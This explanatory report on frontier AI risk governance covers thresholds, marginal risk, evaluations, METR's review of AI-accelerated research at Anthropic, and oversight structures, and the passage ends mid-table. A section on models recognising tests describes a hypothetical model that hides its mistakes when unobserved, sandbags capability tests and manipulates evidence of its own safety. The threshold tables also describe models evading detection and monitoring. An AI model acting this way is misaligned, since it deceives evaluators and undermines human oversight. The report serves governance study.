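Severity thresholds also vary a lot. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites the UK government's risk register for comparison. The register reserves "catastrophic" for events with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. Anthropic's policy uses the term for harms such as threats to human existence. OpenAI's threshold is far lower than either, so its framework covers more kinds of incident, but this does not make the company more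 cautious about any of them.

For decisions, OpenAI uses tiers of ability. They are capability thresholds, and the table gives shortened versions.

| Tier | Cyber offense | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help similar to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Little more help than a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks reliably but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
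| 2 | Lets small organisations scale up attacks by removing existing bottlenecks | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Roughly equals an expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade several kinds of detection |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat unaided | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

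OpenAI considers the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. It has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, and believes that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI states that it estimates the severity and probability of harm in the three areas in the table, and considers both when deciding whether to accept the residual risk. It does not give a maximum probability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is no more specific. It states that the company does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. These documents show which abilities concern OpenAI, but not whether it would release a model that carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe incident each year.

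OpenAI has added safety margins by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It did so in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology, and in August 2026 with Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model as "Critical". This kind of margin makes a company act sooner when it is unsure which tier a model belongs in, but it does not determine how strong the safeguards should be.

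A developer needs a margin between the risk it aims for and the risk it will tolerate. Heron's developer could aim for an added risk of 1 in 50,000 a year while tolerating 1 in 10,000. Its safeguards would then have to remove about 99% of the added risk, which would keep the developer within its tolerance even if there were 100 attempts a year instead of 20. The EU code requires a safety margin that allows for later changes in the model, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave such margins out.

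These thresholds may soon change. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The Heron calculation compared a world with Heron to a world without it, and left out rival models. Suppose a competitor has already released an unprotected model that raises the chance of a successful attack to 8 in 100,000. From that baseline, an unprotected Heron adds only 2 in 100,000 per attempt, or 0.0004 a year, and its safeguards need to remove 75% of the added risk instead of 94%. If the rival model is as capable as Heron, Heron adds no risk and needs no safeguards.

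Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what rival models already create. Absolute risk is the risk the developer's own model poses after safeguards, regardless of what rivals do. The choice between them can matter more than any of the guesses in the earlier table.

The argument for using marginal risk is that it measures what the developer's decision will change. If criminals can already get equally good help elsewhere, withholding Heron prevents few attacks and deprives everyone else of the model. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It gave this as the reason for dropping its earlier commitment to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did.

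Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that this problem is real. They add that the old commitment gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

The case for using absolute risk is that people are exposed to the total. If five companies in turn each release a model that adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, each can report a small increase, but together they have added 1 in 2,000. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep". Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies also count the models they expect rivals to release, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the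 others to.

A fixed baseline avoids this, because the comparison stays the same as models improve. For its second tier of biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools. The Frontier Model Forum reported in mid-2025 that Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before safeguards, while Meta asked whether a model made anything possible that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. The Forum warned that a company may be unable to keep to a fixed standard if its competitors do not. It also noted that the world's risks change for reasons unrelated to AI.

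Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for deciding whether holding back one model would help, but it doesn't measure the total risk. A company that published only marginal figures could report low risk every year while the total risk grew. Anthropic's current policy partly guards against this. The company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and must acknowledge when it considers that risk significant, even if its own contribution is relatively small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. However, Anthropic still makes the comparison with its rivals itself, and it has an interest in the result.

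A shared limit would reduce the need for such comparisons. OpenAI called for one at the end of November 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Under its proposal, leading developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. The thresholds are again based on what models can do, and developers would still have to agree on how much risk "adequate" safeguards may leave.

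### Do the numbers create false precision?

A sceptic could call the exercise in the Heron example worthless. The developer guessed the number of attempts and two success rates, chose a tolerance, and then produced "94%", which sounds like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are. Companies can also manipulate the numbers. If a high estimate would block a release, staff who want the release have a reason to find a lower one, and the inputs are so uncertain that they could easily do so in good faith.

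The usual reply is that a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not anyone calculated it. Campos and colleagues argue that developers reveal how much risk they tolerate through the safeguards they choose, but that most outsiders cannot work out the level from those choices. Suppose Heron's developer refuses to estimate anything and releases the model with safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk. It has accepted an added risk of about 1 in 5,600 if there are 20 attempts a year, or about 1 in 1,100 if there are 100.

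A company can't avoid the difficulty of estimating risk by using words instead of numbers. The EU code lets companies express risk as a score such as "moderate", as a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as ranges of probability and damage. Calling a risk "unlikely" requires the same guesses about attackers as giving it a number, and two managers can agree on the word while one means 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 10,000.

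Koessler and colleagues propose that risk estimates inform a company's decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. If an estimate crosses a limit, for example, the company might have to notify its board or run more tests. Koessler and colleagues also suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps, so that no one can easily manipulate the total estimate.

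The most useful result of the Heron calculation is probably the table rather than the 94% figure. The table shows that the number of attempts matters a great deal and that the developer knows very little about it. Unlike a report that only calls the risk "acceptable", it gives the developer a reason to ask a government agency that may know more, and it gives critics something specific to dispute.

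Numerical estimates are more useful for cyberattacks than for loss of control. Past cyberattacks are on record, attackers make repeated attempts, and researchers can study the steps separately. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method of this kind that researchers have already applied to nine models of cyber risk. Loss of control has no comparable record and no obvious equivalent of "20 attempts a year", so an estimate would mostly reflect the estimator's views. A developer can still describe the scenario, state the highest probability it would accept and publish the range of its experts' answers. If those answers run from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, it should report that range instead of an average.

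## How does a test result become a finding about risk?

The limits in the previous section are useful only if a developer can tell when a model has reached one. Tests give the developer a score. For example, Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, might get through 24 of 40 practice networks (60%). The company can't act on that score until someone works out what it means for people outside the company. That conclusion is a finding, such as "Heron could help a small criminal group shut down a hospital" or "we cannot rule out that it could".

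### From a scenario to a finding

Developers start from a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what stops them today. Heron's developer imagines five criminals with ordinary skills who want to hold a hospital's network to ransom. Security experts tell the company that such groups often get into a network, but defenders usually notice them before they do much damage. Heron would add most to the risk by helping the criminals avoid detection, so the company needs to measure how well it can do that.

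The company cannot let Heron attack a real hospital, so engineers build 40 practice networks. In each one, Heron has to reach a marked file without setting off an alarm. No human defenders watch the networks, which makes Heron's job easier than in a real attack, but Heron also works alone, whereas real criminals could correct its mistakes.

Before running the test, the developer sets a warning score, a result that triggers closer study. The experts think a model able to help the criminals would reach the file in at least half of the networks. The developer sets the warning score lower, at 30%, to allow for poor prompting by its testers and improvements in the model before the next test. If Heron had scored 10%, the developer would have recorded that the model did not yet have the ability. Because Heron scored 60%, the developer needs slower and more expensive evidence.

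Two penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, spend two weeks working with Heron and noting where it gets stuck. The company also runs an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others with only a search engine. The difference between the groups' results is more useful for estimating risk than Heron's own score, because it shows how much the model adds to what people can already do.

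Suppose the experts found that Heron kept setting off alarms in large networks, while the novices got twice as far with it as without it. No formula combines these results into one answer, so someone has to weigh them. A useful finding would state which evidence counted most and what result would have changed the conclusion.

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its policy relies instead on written arguments that a model is safe. This is understandable, since models quickly become too capable for existing tests, but it protects less than a warning score does against adjusting the test to suit the result.

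### Why a low score can settle more than a high one

Most warning tests measure something that a dangerous model could do easily, so a clear failure rules out the dangerous ability, but a pass doesn't show whether the model has it. Swimming two lengths of a pool would be a similar test of whether someone can swim the English Channel. Anyone who fails it can't swim the Channel, but even someone who can swim fifty lengths may be unable to, because the Channel is cold and has tides.

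A high score can mislead if the model has seen similar tasks in training, or if the test measures knowledge when attackers mainly lack money, equipment or practical skill. A developer should therefore investigate further before treating a high score, such as Heron's 60%, as a finding about risk.

A low score rules out an ability only if the testing brought out the best the model can do. Suppose Heron has a 2% chance of getting through a particular network on each attempt. Testers who try five times have only about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, so they will probably report that it failed. An attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. So one round of testing gives only a lower bound on ability, even if nobody improves the tools or prompts.

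A test with few tasks can also miss an ability. If Heron fails all 30 tasks in a test, it may still be able to solve 1 in 10 tasks of that kind, because a model with that success rate would fail all 30 about 4% of the time.

As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and developers lose their simplest way to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, made this point about an Anthropic system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. The model scored near the maximum on all of the tests of AI research ability, so the tests could do little to rule out a coming acceleration in AI progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Public models now succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled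 person up to 27 hours. Building harder tasks and having paid workers attempt them for comparison are both slow.

### Four findings reached under uncertainty

Anthropic began testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with its usual process, in which one team tests the model and a second team criticises the first team's report. The early results were hard to interpret, so the teams went through several more rounds, challenging each other's assumptions. According to the system card, people with the model's help did better on trial tasks related to dangerous weapons, but their attempts still contained critical errors. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need stronger safeguards, but warned of a substantial probability that the next model would.

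In a trial about acquiring biological weapons, participants with access to Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 under ASL-3, a set of stronger protections against the theft of its models and against their use for chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model.

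Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define that level, including the evaluations that would serve as warning signs, before training a model that needed ASL-3. The policy in force in May 2025 described the ASL-4 thresholds in general terms but did not include those detailed evaluations. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The criticism still has some force, because outsiders learn little from hearing that ASL-4 was ruled out if they can't see which result would have led to the opposite conclusion.

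OpenAI made a similar precautionary finding in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software. It treated the product as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The finding of 7 August 2026 that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity came at a much earlier stage, while OpenAI was still developing the model. It was therefore partly a forecast, because further training would change Astra.

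| Model | Main evidence | What remained uncertain | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | People did better with the model's help, but made critical errors | How soon a model would help enough to matter | Threshold not reached |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | People scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help | Whether help in a trial would carry over to a real weapon | Could not rule it out, so ASL-3 applied |
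| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Advanced abilities in biology | Whether a novice would get meaningful help | Treated as "High" |
| Astra, August 2026 | Preliminary results from an unfinished model | What the finished model could do | Might be "Critical"; no classification yet |

No test in any of these cases showed that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's finding changed between February and May 2025 because its evidence of safety had weakened, which was enough to bring in the stronger safeguards.

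### The price of caution

The rule behind the last three findings is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule that out. This makes sense when missing a danger would be much worse than a false alarm. Suppose that extra safeguards would cost Heron's developer $10 million, and that releasing a dangerous Heron without them would cause $500 million of damage. If the safeguards would prevent all of that damage, they are worth adding whenever the probability that Heron is dangerous exceeds 2%. If they would prevent half of it, the probability must exceed 4%. Either way, a developer that waited until it thought Heron was probably dangerous would act far too late.

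The calculation also shows that the rule is ambiguous unless the company states a probability threshold. A developer can hardly ever rule anything out completely, so "cannot rule out" has to mean that the probability is above some level. Without a stated level, readers may assume different ones, as they do with the word "unlikely".

False alarms are also common when the dangerous ability is rare. Suppose a company tests 20 models and two have the ability. A cautious warning score flags both, along with six harmless ones. Expert testing clears three of the six, which leaves five models under strict safeguards, three of them unnecessarily. The company has caught both dangerous models, but the three harmless ones now refuse some questions from students and vaccine researchers, and may have launched late.

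If a company treats every new model as having crossed a threshold, staff can no longer use the threshold to tell which models need the most attention. A developer can limit this problem by setting a date for further tests and deciding which results would let it withdraw the finding. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it needed more detailed study to assess the risk conclusively. Without a plan for further tests, a precaution can become permanent because nobody has a reason to revisit it.

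### The hardest case: AI that speeds up AI research

Developers use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of models. If this makes progress much faster, dangerous abilities of every kind could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Testing for this speed-up is harder than testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, because it requires measuring the pace of a whole company, and Anthropic can't compare itself with an identical company that works without AI.

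#### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic has changed how it describes this danger. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The current policy has a single threshold that Anthropic can meet in either of two ways. One is a model that could replace its entire research staff, as the previous section described. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

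- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in its models' overall abilities, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
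- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a company that normally gains a factor of 3 each year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms, for a total factor of 9. At double the rate, it would gain a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

Doubling the productivity of researchers may speed up their research by much less than a factor of two. If an engineer writes code twice as fast but still waits a week for an experiment to finish, the project does not take half the time.

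This makes staff surveys a poor guide to the threshold. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the staff. In February 2026, its researchers reported a median productivity gain of 2x from Claude Opus 4.6, and the average for Mythos Preview was about 4x. By October, users of the best internal model reported an average of about 12x, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* No other public evidence suggests that the company was moving 12 times as fast.

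#### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR's staff then studied Anthropic's pace from inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

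METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared how fast an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number rose before and after October 2025. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

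These ranges are wider than they look. If the index tracks the kind of progress in Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.5 would raise the yearly factor from 9 to 27, and an acceleration of 2.8 would raise it to about 470.

Anthropic's own estimates had risen from at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who sees only public models will therefore notice an acceleration late.

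METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought new hires, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. Interviewees told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and rarely made important contributions alone.

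The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may be where models improve fastest. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The policy's threshold requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress, so a slow baseline would make a doubling too easy to find. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently and that the index had sometimes understated improvements in real use.

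How capable a model appears can depend heavily on the measure, as with an internal model that METR's report calls Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month's progress, yet did far better than Mythos Preview on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic built it for internal research and did not give it the general skills that raise the index score.

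Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes would have increased the risk METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

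#### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 and did not consider the threshold met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

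Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private version, which was extremely close to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the later study and Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic had now crossed it.

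Because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, no reanalysis of the same data could show whether the true figure is above or below 2. The disagreement is also partly about what to do with a result like 1.97. If a threshold exists to give early warning, it is sensible to prepare at 1.97 exactly as one would at 2.

Anthropic announced its decision about the threshold in a document for investors, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold.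 It based this on how fast it was progressing overall and on the abilities it expected later models to have, not on anything its existing models had shown.

The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. Faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would decide too late. Both Anthropic's finding and the Astra finding rest on forecasts.

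But a forecast is harder to check than a test result. Anthropic did not state which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and its forecasts were among the material it redacted from METR's study. The finding was important enough to deserve its own public explanation, but Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November.

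#### What Anthropic activated

On the eve of the share sale, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll does not specify which part, but it was presumably the company's plan for automated research, since Anthropic had just declared that threshold met.

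Under that plan, Anthropic will log all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or models. It will also fund ambitious security research, assess its models' behavior systematically, and try to make its own testers better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to report weaknesses. Its risk reports will cover progress on all of this, and at least one outside expert will review them.

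The policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not use or steal a model to cause catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting those recommendations on its own. Declaring the threshold met therefore starts a programme of work but does not in itself require the company to slow down.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained model that advances the frontier work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting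 period addresses the problem of late evidence by giving people time to study a model before its work affects the next one.

### When a model recognises a test

The reasoning so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Models increasingly notice signs of a test, such as an artificial setting or an unlikely temptation, and some mention this in their written reasoning. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

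The problem is most serious for tests of whether a model will behave well. Suppose Heron conceals its mistakes in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. In 1,000 tests, staff would see it conceal a mistake about 5 times instead of 50, and would underestimate the rate of concealment tenfold. Running another 10,000 tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

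Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version and found no serious misbehavior. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments. Apollo was right not to treat the clean result as reassuring, but this left Anthropic with less evidence than it had planned for.

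A model might also recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly, which would undermine a rule-out test because it depends on the model doing its best. Testers can train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which makes an ability harder to hide. They can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. If Heron handles difficult networks for the company's engineers every day but fails easy ones in the test, the low score doesn't rule out the ability.

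The difficulty grows once AI does much of a company's research, because a model may then help produce the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence in that situation, including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Heron's developer could start by keeping Heron away from the tests, scoring and logs that people use to judge it.

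## Who decides, and who can overrule them?

A finding such as "Heron could help a small criminal group shut down a hospital" has no effect until someone with authority acts on it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive holds most of that authority. The companies differ in who advises the chief executive, who learns of the decision and who can undo it.

### OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that may have reached the "High" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for slower, more thorough tests.

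If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also receives a safeguards report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. That person may reject the group's recommendation or decide without consulting it, because the group has no power to "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

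The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. For now, the group's main power is to put an objection on record. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to some limits on sensitive material. An override would therefore be hard to hide inside the company. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model, but it doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation.

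The next level up is the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee systemic risk.

A board's right to reverse a decision is much less useful if the board learns of the decision late. The board can order the company to take a model offline, but it cannot undo an attack that someone has already used the model to carry out. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", which is weaker than notice of each important decision before it takes effect. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about moving a model to the next stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how many the group will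 see.

The strongest power OpenAI's board has is to dismiss the chief executive, and it has used that power once. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman in a dispute about his candor rather than about a particular model. Within five days, after almost all of the staff had threatened to leave, it agreed to take him back. Any director who now considers reversing one of Altman's decisions knows that the board backed down.

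The group also depends on the people who prepare its evidence, and a dispute arose in August 2026 over what had happened to them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. If so, these leaders still report to someone whose job is safety, which matters more than whether they sit in one team. All these roles may change again, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

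### Anthropic

Anthropic makes its broadest decisions about risk through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, internal experts write each report, and other staff check it for weak reasoning and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

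The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, checks major contracts against the policy, and interprets the policy where it is unclear. The approval requirement appears to give the officer a veto, but the policy doesn't state what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

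The policy also does not require the officer to be independent of the research they review. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A founder can probably tell the chief executive that he is wrong more easily than a hired compliance manager could. But a founder also owns a large stake in the company, and a chief science officer wants the research to go ahead.

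After approving a report, the two executives promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. Including the feedback is a good rule because it lets directors see what the company's own staff doubted. In most cases, the board and the Trust learn of decisions after the executives have made them. The executives need their approval only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision.

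Anthropic designed the Trust so that its members would have no financial interest in the company and would eventually choose a majority of the board. The Trust had little power over risk decisions until April 2026, when version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed it to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report. The choice of reviewers also requires the Trust's approval, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly.

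Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that too much is missing, so executives cannot avoid a review by calling their own redactions minor.

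Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see a nearly complete text and may publish their criticisms, as long as they protect confidential information.

The Trust can therefore make sure that a credible outsider examines the company's reasoning, but it cannot use a review to stop a model. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then, the executives have approved the report. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

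Williams and Freund, who analysed version 3.0 of the policy, suggested requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability. They thought this would add little burden and make the company more accountable. The July 2026 version does not include such a rule.

The Trust's strongest power is indirect. It elects directors, who can dismiss a chief executive. However, Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

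### Google DeepMind and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* named three councils that might approve the response when a model reaches a warning level: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council. The company would make a model generally available only after a suitable governance body had found the case for its safety adequate.

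The councils approve rather than advise, which sounds stronger than OpenAI's arrangement. But the framework gives the three councils only as examples, so an outsider can't tell which one would handle a particular model. It also doesn't explain whether the chief executive can overrule them or when Alphabet's board hears about a disagreement.

xAI described a simpler arrangement in its 2025 risk management framework. It intended to name a risk owner for each main area, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. This makes it clear whom to ask about a risk, but not who could challenge the answer.

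### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide these roles according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors maintains. The first line consists of the teams that do the work and take the risks. The second line is a separate risk or compliance function that challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing what they claim and reports directly to the board.

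For Heron, the research team would own the risk that the model escapes from its training environment. The risk function would question whether the isolation was good enough. The auditors would check whether the testers ran the tests in their report and whether anyone raised the 30% warning score after seeing the results, but they would not try to judge how dangerous Heron was.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could reveal risks that nobody was managing, make existing risk management more effective and help the board oversee the executives. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he added that internal audit could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns.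 He thought internal audit might not be enough, but considered it an obvious first step that developers should not skip.

Judging by their published policies, the companies are strongest in the second line and weakest in the third. OpenAI's second line includes the Safety Advisory Group and regular legal and compliance reviews, but leadership appoints the group and can ignore its advice, so the group is not very separate from leadership. OpenAI's governance framework mentions outside audits of information security but no internal audit of how the company makes decisions about model risk. Google DeepMind's councils also belong to the second line, and its framework states no role for internal audit.

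Anthropic comes closer to having a third line. It regularly reviews its own compliance, and about once a year it commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The firm does not assess whether the decisions were good, and the policy does not require it to report to the board.

Even a modest review of this kind can find something useful. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's best performance. The delay hardly mattered, but without those techniques the model could have looked less capable than it was. Anthropic judged the risk from this to be low.

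Each signatory of the White House accord has promised to form an internal team by 31 December, and these teams may fill part of the gap. They would resemble internal audit, except that they must also make sure problems are fixed. A team that designs the fixes itself will later be checking its own work.

### Who would approve a large training run?

The table applies these arrangements to one decision, whether to start a large training run. The last column shows how Heron's developer could divide the roles using the three lines model.

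| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Heron's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
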